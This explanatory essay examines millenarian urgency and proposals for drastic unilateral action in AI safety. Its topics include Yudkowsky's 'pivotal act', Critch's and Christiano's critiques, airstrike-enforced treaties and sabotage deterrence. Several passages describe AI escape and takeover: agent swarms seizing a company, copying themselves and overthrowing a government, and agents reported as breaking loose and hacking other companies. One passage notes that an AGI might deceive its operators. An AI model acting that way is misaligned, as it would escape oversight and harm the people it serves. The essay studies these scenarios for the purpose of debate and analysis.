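# Millenarian Urgency and Drastic Unilateral Action in AI Safety Strategy

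## What are millenarian urgency and drastic unilateral action?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people in the field expect a catastrophe within years, possibly one that kills everyone. A few have proposed that whoever first controls a powerful enough AI should use it to disable every rival project, or that states should strike or seize the computers that train AI. Critics see an old pattern in this, in which people who believe the world is about to end stop feeling bound by ordinary rules. Defenders reply that an alarming warning can still be correct. Testing either view requires definitions, beginning with those that historians of religion use for people who expect the end of the world.

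### Millenarianism

Millenarianism, or millennialism, is the expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfected one will replace it. The word comes from Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied revolutionary Christian movements in medieval and Reformation Europe, gave the classic definition, and *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024) starts from it. Cohn's millenarians expect a salvation that the faithful will enjoy as a group, on this earth, soon and suddenly. They expect supernatural agencies to bring it about and life to become perfect, not merely better.

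Wessinger, a scholar of religion at Loyola University New Orleans, found that this definition excluded too many movements. Some expect salvation in heaven, or both in heaven and on earth, and some expect a change that is less than total. The agents also don't have to be supernatural. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* gives the example of groups who expect extraterrestrials to transform human life in accordance with natural laws. Wessinger still requires the change to be imminent and collective, but the agent or plan behind it only has to be superhuman.

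Other scholars also apply the word to secular movements. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, draws on Cohn and on Michael Barkun, another standard authority, for a definition with three elements: the destruction of the world as it is, a perfect world afterwards, and a redeemer who casts down the evil and raises up the righteous. He counts revolutionary socialism and fascism under this definition because both made the old religious promises but replaced prophecy with science, the body of believers with the *Volk*, and the Kingdom of Heaven with the secular state. Barkun's own work on the American radical right covers both secular and Christian movements. The broad definition lets scholars ask whether people who hold similar expectations on different grounds also behave alike, but it can include almost anyone who expects sudden and enormous change.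 Critics and defenders of AI safety disagree over whether the field fits the definition, and fitting it would not show that a forecast is false.

Wessinger divides millennial beliefs into catastrophic and progressive, according to how believers expect the new world to arrive. Catastrophic millennialists think that humanity is in constant decline and that the new world will come only through the violent destruction of the old. Progressive millennialists think that things are improving and that people can build the new order themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. Wessinger developed the progressive category while writing about Annie Besant, the British Theosophist and campaigner for Indian Home Rule, and at first assumed that such movements would be peaceful. Then contributors to a book she was editing identified Nazism, the Khmer Rouge and Mao's Great Leap Forward as progressive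 millennial movements. Whether believers are pessimistic about the present therefore doesn't reliably show whether they are dangerous.

Believers' expectations also change. Wessinger reports that people who feel persecuted tend to expect more catastrophe, while groups that reconcile with society come to expect the end further in the future. Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions whom Wessinger quotes, describes a "managed millennialism" in which salvation is close enough for effort to matter but not so close that it disrupts daily life. Managed millennialism avoids urgency, which is the belief that a catastrophe is near enough to leave little time for ordinary remedies. Urgency is millenarian when the catastrophe is the end of the world as people know it.

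Believers who expect the same events can disagree about what they must do. Most preach or withdraw from a society they think sinful, and wait for God to do the rest. Some arm themselves for the troubles they foresee but fight only if attacked. Revolutionaries think they must bring the change about themselves. *New Religious Movements* describes catastrophic and progressive revolutionaries as closer to each other than either is to the peaceful believers of its own kind, because both divide the world rigidly into good and evil.

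Another group believes that the disaster is coming but that human action can still prevent it, a view Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism. In the late 1980s, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American new religious movement, chanted "decrees" to ward off nuclear war, and followers of a Catholic visionary in Bayside, New York, prayed the rosary for a similar purpose. Wessinger also lists violence among the means such believers have chosen. People who want to halt AI development by force aim to avert a catastrophe, not hasten one, so this is the closest category in the scholarship.

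### Why some researchers fear extinction, and how soon

The argument that AI could kill everyone runs as follows. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train such a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing out its goals, and they have no reliable way to check what it will pursue once it is capable enough to act on its own. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no one able to switch the system off. A superintelligence whose goals differed from human ones would therefore have reason to take control, and people would probably fail to stop it because it would be better at planning, hacking and persuasion. It could kill people without hating them, either because they were in the way or because it had other uses for the land and energy that keep them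 alive.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has described how an AI takeover might begin. As Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence, according to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Other researchers take some comfort from existing models. One crux in a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil was how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem to be nice (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what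 we should do next*).

Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that some people in the industry say extinction could come within the decade. The best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports the doubling time more strongly than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by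 less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A 27-hour horizon on a test therefore does not mean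 that a company can give a model 27 hours of ordinary work and expect it to finish.

The finding that influenced forecasters most was about AI's role in its own development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

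If AI speeds up AI research, better models could build still better ones in a loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously expected. He is less sure that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Readers tended to merge these two conclusions.

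Most forecasters had already been underestimating AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and just slightly. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

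That record makes it hard to dismiss short-timeline forecasts as hype, but it does not vindicate the most dramatic ones. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives during 2027, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own project's work and put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. A good record on benchmarks is also only indirect evidence about extinction, which depends on what goals a superintelligence has as well as when someone builds it.

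By November 2026 the same group had brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Such a system would be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government exists within a year. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he puts the chance that AI takes over in the next year at about 10%.

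Figures like these are easy to misread because "timelines" can refer to when a capability arrives, when human decisions stop mattering, or when everyone dies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws these distinctions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

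### Two scales for drastic action

People who accept such forecasts can still disagree widely about what to do. Their proposals differ in how coercive they are, meaning how far they rely on threats or harm to override someone's choice, and independently in who has authorised them. An action is unilateral when one person, group or state takes it without the consent of the others it affects.

| Action | How coercive | Who has authorised it |
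|---|---|---|
| A protest outside an AI company | Hardly at all, unless it blocks the doors | No one needs to, where the law protects protest |
| A national law limiting AI training | Fines and closures, with police behind them | A legislature, for those under its jurisdiction |
| A treaty enforced by arms | Up to military attack on a violator | The states that signed it |
| One state's sabotage of another's AI project | Destruction of property, possibly deaths | The attacking government alone |
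| A company disabling its rivals | Loss of the rivals' work, perhaps without bloodshed | The company's own leaders |
| An attack by one person | Arson, injury or killing | No one |

A government that secretly sabotages a foreign laboratory acts unilaterally, even if it follows its own laws and many officials signed the order, because the people whose work it destroys had no part in making those laws. The treaty has a milder form of the same problem, because a state that refused to sign has not consented to its enforcement. But that state knows the rule in advance and can avoid the penalty by complying. Coercion by states is lawful force when it follows known rules, so that people can foresee and avoid it. This includes enforcement of the treaty and the national law, but not secret sabotage.

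The treaty and the company show why "coercive" and "unilateral" need separate scales. Enforcing the treaty might mean bombing a data centre, but many governments would have agreed on the rule beforehand. The company might shut down its competitors' computers through software alone and injure nobody, yet a handful of executives would have decided a technology's future for everyone else. The company's case is how people usually picture a pivotal act, a single action large enough to prevent anyone from later building AI that destroys humanity. An observer using only one scale would have to either rank the company as more moderate than the treaty, or put someone who asks governments for an enforceable treaty, airstrikes included, in the same class as someone who attacks an office.

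Coercion and acting alone also raise different objections. Coercion injures people and invites retaliation, even when it has wide support. A person who acts alone may have misjudged the danger or the remedy, and nobody is in a position to stop them. This second objection applies to AI companies as well as to people who want to halt AI. A company that trains a superintelligence acts without the consent of most of the people it affects, and many who fear AI regard this as the original unilateral act.

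Urgency does not by itself determine a position on either scale. Lifland and colleagues, whose timelines are among the shortest, ask for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their research and models. Both proposals would be drastic for the industry, but neither calls for attacking it.

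Critics who say that urgency leads to force may mean that people who come to believe the end is near become more willing to support or commit coercion than they would otherwise have been. This causal claim hardly depends on whether the belief is true, since a failed prophecy can move people as strongly as a sound forecast. Testing it requires comparing these believers with people who expect the same catastrophe later, and with people who expect it just as soon but stay peaceful. Whether a short deadline justifies force is a separate question, which depends on how good the forecast is, whether the act would work, what harm it would do, and whether a slower remedy is still available. Believers might turn to force without good reason, or have a good reason and still refrain.

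## What is a pivotal act, and why did some safety thinkers want one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, wanted a term to distinguish actions that would decide whether humanity survives AI from the many that might help a little. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site where he set down such definitions, describes a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. A pivotal act did not originally have to involve force.

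He defined the term so strictly because he expected people to apply it too loosely. For example, researchers applying for a grant to prevent extinction may propose a paper they know they can finish, such as one on self-driving lorries and unemployment, and argue that unemployment makes countries hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that goes well and a black ace is one that ends in catastrophe. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. A cure for cancer wouldn't count because AI development would continue afterwards.

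Several of the entry's examples harm nobody. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best minds far surpass today's. Another is a limited AI that copies fifty researchers into a computer and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that each day outside gives them about 27 years to work on making AI safe. But the list also includes preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, which implies stopping other people, and this is the sense that caught on. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that most of the people its writer heard discussing the term, starting in 2020, had learned it from context without reading the definition.

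### "Melt all GPUs"

The best-known example is releasing self-replicating nanomachines into the open air to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Yudkowsky gave this example in a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In Yudkowsky's best case, only a few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years, and they might all have the sense not to make it more intelligent. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would increase its intelligence until it destroyed the world. He therefore thought someone had to use the first AGI to "flip the gameboard" before then. He reasoned that the act would need superhuman AI, since if people could do it unaided, they could do it now.

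He said in the same message that he did not favour this, because nanomachines in the open world would meet endless complications. An AI that could design and release them safely would therefore be harder to build than one for some other pivotal act. He had another act in mind but did not disclose it, saying only that it too was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without disgrace. He used melting the GPUs to convey roughly how much power the real act would need and how badly people would take it. He could also assure anyone who was appalled by the example that he did not plan to do it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he used the example to test other people's safety proposals. If a proposal could only produce an AI too weak to shut down the world's GPUs, he argued, that AI would also be too weak to stop a careless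 company from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's disclaimer rejected only this example, which he thought was needlessly difficult. He still held that somebody would have to do something about as drastic. One reader asked whether the disclaimer had ever reassured anyone. Another defended it as a way to keep a theoretical discussion from turning into advocacy.

Ngo suggested a gentler act, using AI to make faster progress than humans can on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied that an AI might become far better than people at mathematics without wanting anything in the outside world. Later events partly support both of them. Todd's review of forecasts showed that AI has since become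 very good at mathematics, and no AI has taken over. But the same generation of AI also acts on its own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July.

### The argument and its deadline

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AI could cause extinction but rejects the pivotal act. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, reported that he had heard the same argument for it from dozens of people:

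1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two statements. One of his readers doubted the second and asked why a safe AGI could not protect people by supplying vaccines or deterring attackers, without shutting anyone down. But the reader also noted that safety work takes time, so a careful project that built AGI first might still lose its lead to a careless one. Defence also has to work against every attacker, and nobody knows whether AI will make defence or attack easier.

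Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nobody else will stop the other projects in time. Yudkowsky estimated in *AGI Ruin* that within two years after the first actor gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Governments would have to recognise the danger, agree on a rule and enforce it everywhere within that period, and he did not believe they would.

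The time limit in this argument is the gap between the first AGI and the moment when careless developers catch up, whenever that first AGI arrives. A person who expects AGI in 2060 could still want a pivotal act if they think the gap will be short and governments will be useless, while someone who expects AGI next year would see no need for one if they trust governments to respond to a clear demonstration. Near dates strengthen the argument indirectly, because they leave less time to prepare governments. Pessimism about institutions matters more, and forecasts are not its only source. One of Critch's readers suspected that some founders of the field had written off regulation partly because they were libertarians.

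The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the more risk the argument can justify. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He meant to show that current methods fell far short of even this low standard. Accepting such a risk makes sense only to someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die otherwise, and if that forecast were moderately wrong, accepting it would be monstrous.

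### Critch's case against holding the intention

Critch thinks a plan to shut down other AI projects by force does harm years before anyone can carry it out. He counts methods as force if they violate property rights or the norms of public communication, even if they injure nobody. His examples are hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns against them, and threatening such actions unless the competitors shut down.

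An organisation with this plan has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people make poor partners, so other institutions stop cooperating with them. As the staff grows, they also begin to distrust each other, because a newcomer who voices an ordinary outside opinion may look like a future defector. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), his second essay on the subject, Critch adds that the chief executive has to worry about theft, because developers who are willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

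Staff change jobs and talk, so rival companies would also learn that one laboratory meant to destroy their equipment, and they would fear for their physical safety if the attack went wrong. They would then have a reason to win the AI race themselves and would take more risks to do it, so a plan meant to end the race would speed it up.

These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch had no case to test them on. He noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. A reader of the second essay thought the intention would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would persuade its owners to drop a bad plan or adopt a good one, and rivals could foresee this. But rivals would have to trust in advance that a hostile laboratory's AGI will be aligned and persuasive. The argument also doesn't address the years of recruitment and suspicion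 before the AGI exists.

Critch's second objection is to the argument's logic. In the second step, he would replace "the group allows" other projects to continue with "the world allows" it. The premises show that somebody must stop the dangerous projects, but proponents conclude, without support, that the first group must do it. A company on the way to AGI will develop other startling capabilities first, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

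He does think that humanity should have the means to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a reckless national project. His example is a device that disables electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which would do much less damage than bombs. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build and hold these weapons themselves. Using an AGI to direct the attack would add another danger, because the AGI might be deceiving them.

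Critch wrote partly because of how people around him talked. At events, some told him that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then said they were joking when he pressed them, but at least a dozen others were serious. He considered them a minority of the community, though there is no survey from the time to check this against.

### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

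Readers who accepted much of this still thought Critch had missed the disagreement. One wrote that people who want a pivotal act imagine a world like the present one, where they are worried about extinction and most powerful organisations are not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot persuade it to take the job. On this view, they had considered outside help and judged it unlikely, so they had not committed a fallacy.

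Yudkowsky replied by challenging Critch to first win a ban on gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more contagious or deadly. He thought this should be far easier than building a worldwide system for destroying AI hardware. If governments would not do it after a pandemic, he saw no reason to expect better of them on AI. The test is fair but limited, since gain-of-function research is only one case. Ngo pointed out elsewhere that governments had once imposed a ban, though it did not last, and others cited the treaties that have kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

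Critch proposed a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about the change of course that a pivotal act would impose all at once. His second essay illustrates this with an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Building this would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters, installed them in their own territories and secured their own networks. Critch does not claim that the process would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to fear a sudden attempt to take control.

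Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded mild because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. There is a real gap in the proposal, because a process such as a treaty enforced by arms can still coerce those who never joined it.

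Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected more to making pivotal acts unmentionable than to pivotal processes. He suspected that something sudden and local would be necessary. He also thought that plans with many participants hide their flaws and that committees might delay a careful project until a careless one overtook it. Refusing to act causes no direct harm but may still lead to it, as he thought happened when American regulators held up COVID-19 tests. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be needed should want people to have thought about it calmly in advance. He estimated a chance of about 2 to 5% that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. The researcher arguing with him gave about the same figure for pivotal acts. Another participant thought the two sides should compare specific outcomes, because a process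 has no advantage if no process leads to a safe world, and nobody had described one in enough detail to judge.

### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but he criticizes the pivotal act as strongly as Critch does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the idea misguided because no single act has to remove the danger. Aligned AI could reduce it gradually by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI would do, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

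His political objection is that a company strong enough to take away everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, whatever limited policy it had in mind. Existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond. Yudkowsky had no good answer to this. He admitted in one exchange that, even if alignment were solved, he could not see how the labs' current owners or their governments would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The Stuxnet computer worm, probably the work of two states, is a discouraging practical precedent. It attacked one known type of machine in Iran and destroyed perhaps a tenth of the country's centrifuges, whereas a pivotal act would have to reach every serious AI project, along with its spare hardware and offline backups.

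Christiano shares much of the pessimism about institutions. He agrees that humanity can bungle even basic challenges, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident that it would handle AI well. But while an effective AI policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, he thinks it is more likely than survival is by Yudkowsky's own estimates. Despair about governments therefore supports a pivotal act only if one is also confident that a private company would do better while using an AI that may kill everyone. Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident.

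### The turn to policy

MIRI has since put its effort into persuading governments. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and argued that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe. MIRI has also proposed an international treaty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leading figure at MIRI, made the case to the public in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress in January 2026.

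In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a similar change across the whole community. He sorts strategies into two. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Under Plan C, if the world can't agree on a pause, the leading companies that take alignment seriously stop together on the brink of superintelligence. They spend their lead over the others on alignment research, then release a hopefully aligned superintelligence just before the others catch up. Until about 2023, Alexander says, the conventional wisdom was that Plan A had little chance and people should prepare for Plan C. Then ChatGPT alerted the public, and a pause began to look more achievable than anyone had expected.

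This history is evidence against a simple link between urgency and unilateral action. Forecasters came to expect AGI sooner in those years, yet MIRI and many others moved towards plans that depend on governments and public consent, because they now thought institutions were more likely to act. The shift also fits Critch's prediction that evidence would bring in outside help, although no government has yet stopped the race.

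Unilateral plans have not disappeared. Alexander thinks the community has turned too far against them. Newer members don't know that anyone ever considered Plan C, or think it is a plot to distract them from Plan A, while older members scorn it as debunked long ago. He wants companies to prepare for it as a backup while still working for a pause. He admits that it is dangerous but says it is hard to think of anything better for a world that cannot get a pause in time. This is the missing premise of the pivotal act, now stated as a conditional. Plan C also resembles the older plan in what it requires of the first superintelligence released. Careless companies will still be able to build an unsafe one when they catch up, so the first must either stop them or be able to protect everyone from whatever they build.

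### Racing to be first

A company that fears AI and builds it anyway starts from similar premises. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, entered the field despite the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that how a company builds it matters enormously when many others can build it too. As in the argument for a pivotal act, the premise is that others will go ahead regardless, so a careful developer does more good by taking part than by staying out. But Amodei draws a milder conclusion. He proposes legislation for the industry and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken, and he does not propose disabling other developers.

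In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment, and then complete an intelligence explosion and "gamble on a pivotal act". CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed but gives three arguments for it: it is one of the few plans that anyone has laid out in full, commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The final step is CA23's interpretation, and Anthropic has not announced any such intention.

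Soares also criticises the claim that a company can race more safely than its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he (posting as So8res, 2026) says he is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to build it more safely than somebody else would. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) shows that the safety motive does little to reassure some outsiders. The pseudonymous rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, recalls that Amodei once said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" and argues that the leading companies have only accelerated since their chief executives signed a warning about extinction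 in 2023.

A company with no fear of catastrophe would also want to be first, because the leader attracts customers and investors, so none of this proves that such fear drives the race. An executive can also sincerely believe the safety argument while profiting from it. But the argument does remove a reason to stop. Any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it, so several can follow it at once, and each will take the others' speed as proof that it was right to enter.

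The race most resembles a pivotal act at its end, when the leader has to decide how to use its lead. Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months, but CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than one month. A company with such a short lead would have almost no time for the alignment research that was supposed to justify racing, and would face the pressure Critch described in 2022 to use a powerful AI before its competitors could respond.

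## When have AI safety thinkers asked states to use force?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought this was far too little, and TIME published his alternative. He had earlier imagined an AI company using its own AI to disable the world's GPUs, but now he wanted governments to act openly, through domestic laws and an international treaty. Within days a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

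### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide and indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should do this even if the country threatened nuclear retaliation, because he considered extinction by AI worse than a full nuclear exchange.

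MIRI's draft treaty follows the same plan. As Yudkowsky summarises it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), states would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He imagines North Korea, which is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China would tell North Korea to shut it down and, if diplomacy failed, would destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept the risk.

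Under this proposal, the member states' armed forces would use force on the authority of the treaty. The deadline is vaguer than the article's tone suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. According to the *Transcript* of an early 2023 question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*, he said that timelines are very hard to project, though humanity seemed unlikely to have another thirty years. A reviewer for Lawfare noted that his book with Soares also spends little time on when AGI will arrive, but still proposes suspending all work towards it. Yudkowsky's urgency comes from his view that safety needs decades and that less time than that is left, so someone who expected superintelligence in fifteen years could accept the argument as readily as someone who expected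 it in two.

Many readers asked why he had mentioned airstrikes at all. He replied that wars often start because one side fails to foresee what will provoke the other, so an alliance should state in advance what it will attack. In 2026 he gave the example of Hitler, who supposedly read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings himself and mistook them for weakness before he invaded Poland. A reader corrected him, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced both himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If so, plainer wording might not have helped. An AI treaty could have the same problem, since a government that does not believe superintelligence would kill everyone may also not believe that other governments would risk nuclear war to prevent it.

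The most serious objection came from a participant in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum debate about the article, who argued that attacking a country whether or not it has signed a treaty isn't a way of enforcing the treaty. Another participant replied that a country flagrantly developing biological weapons might expect military action even if it had never signed the convention against them. He added that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and that small countries would probably give way. Yudkowsky conceded more than this defender did. He agreed that most treaties, including the one against nuclear proliferation, bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that threatens outsiders "extraordinary".

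His precedent was Israel's airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, and a participant in the forum debate added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Neither attack led to a war. But in both cases a nuclear power acted alone, without a treaty, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. The two strikes are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an alliance bombed a data centre in Russia or China.

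### Yudkowsky's remarks about nuclear war

Yudkowsky's article did not propose using nuclear weapons on data centres, though some opponents claimed that it did. In a note added two days later, he explained that he had been referring to the risk that another country would retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

Other remarks are harder to defend. Three days after the article appeared, someone on social media asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive "to form a viable reproductive population", with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the post because he worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

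The philosopher Émile Torres, who once promoted this community's ideas and now campaigns against them, quoted the answer in Truthdig's *Before It's Too Late, Buddy* (2023). Estimates of the smallest viable human population range from 150 people to a more cautious 40,000, so Torres concluded that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion deaths. Torres also thought Yudkowsky's opposition to a nuclear first strike hardly mattered if the conventional strikes he favoured led to a nuclear war anyway.

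The post shows that Yudkowsky would prefer a war that killed nearly everyone to the creation of AGI, but not that he expected his policy to cause such a war. Most people would make the same choice if they were certain that AGI would kill everyone, and he is close to certain. But a government that adopted his preference without good grounds for his certainty could cause that war to prevent an extinction that was never going to happen.

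He withdrew another remark completely. Speaking without a script, he had wondered aloud how the United States and China could come to sign a treaty to enforce a ban with nuclear weapons. When someone brought this up later, he said he had forgotten it. He said he had been trying to picture a world that had already survived, and he apologised for the phrasing and the example.

### Deterrence by sabotage

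A treaty needs governments to agree, and in 2023 Yudkowsky himself did not expect them to. One participant in the debates about his article had said they wished China would sabotage American AI projects. The reasoning was that if every country sabotaged the others' projects, nobody would build dangerous AI, even without an agreement.

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a similar idea as national policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's AI chief. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

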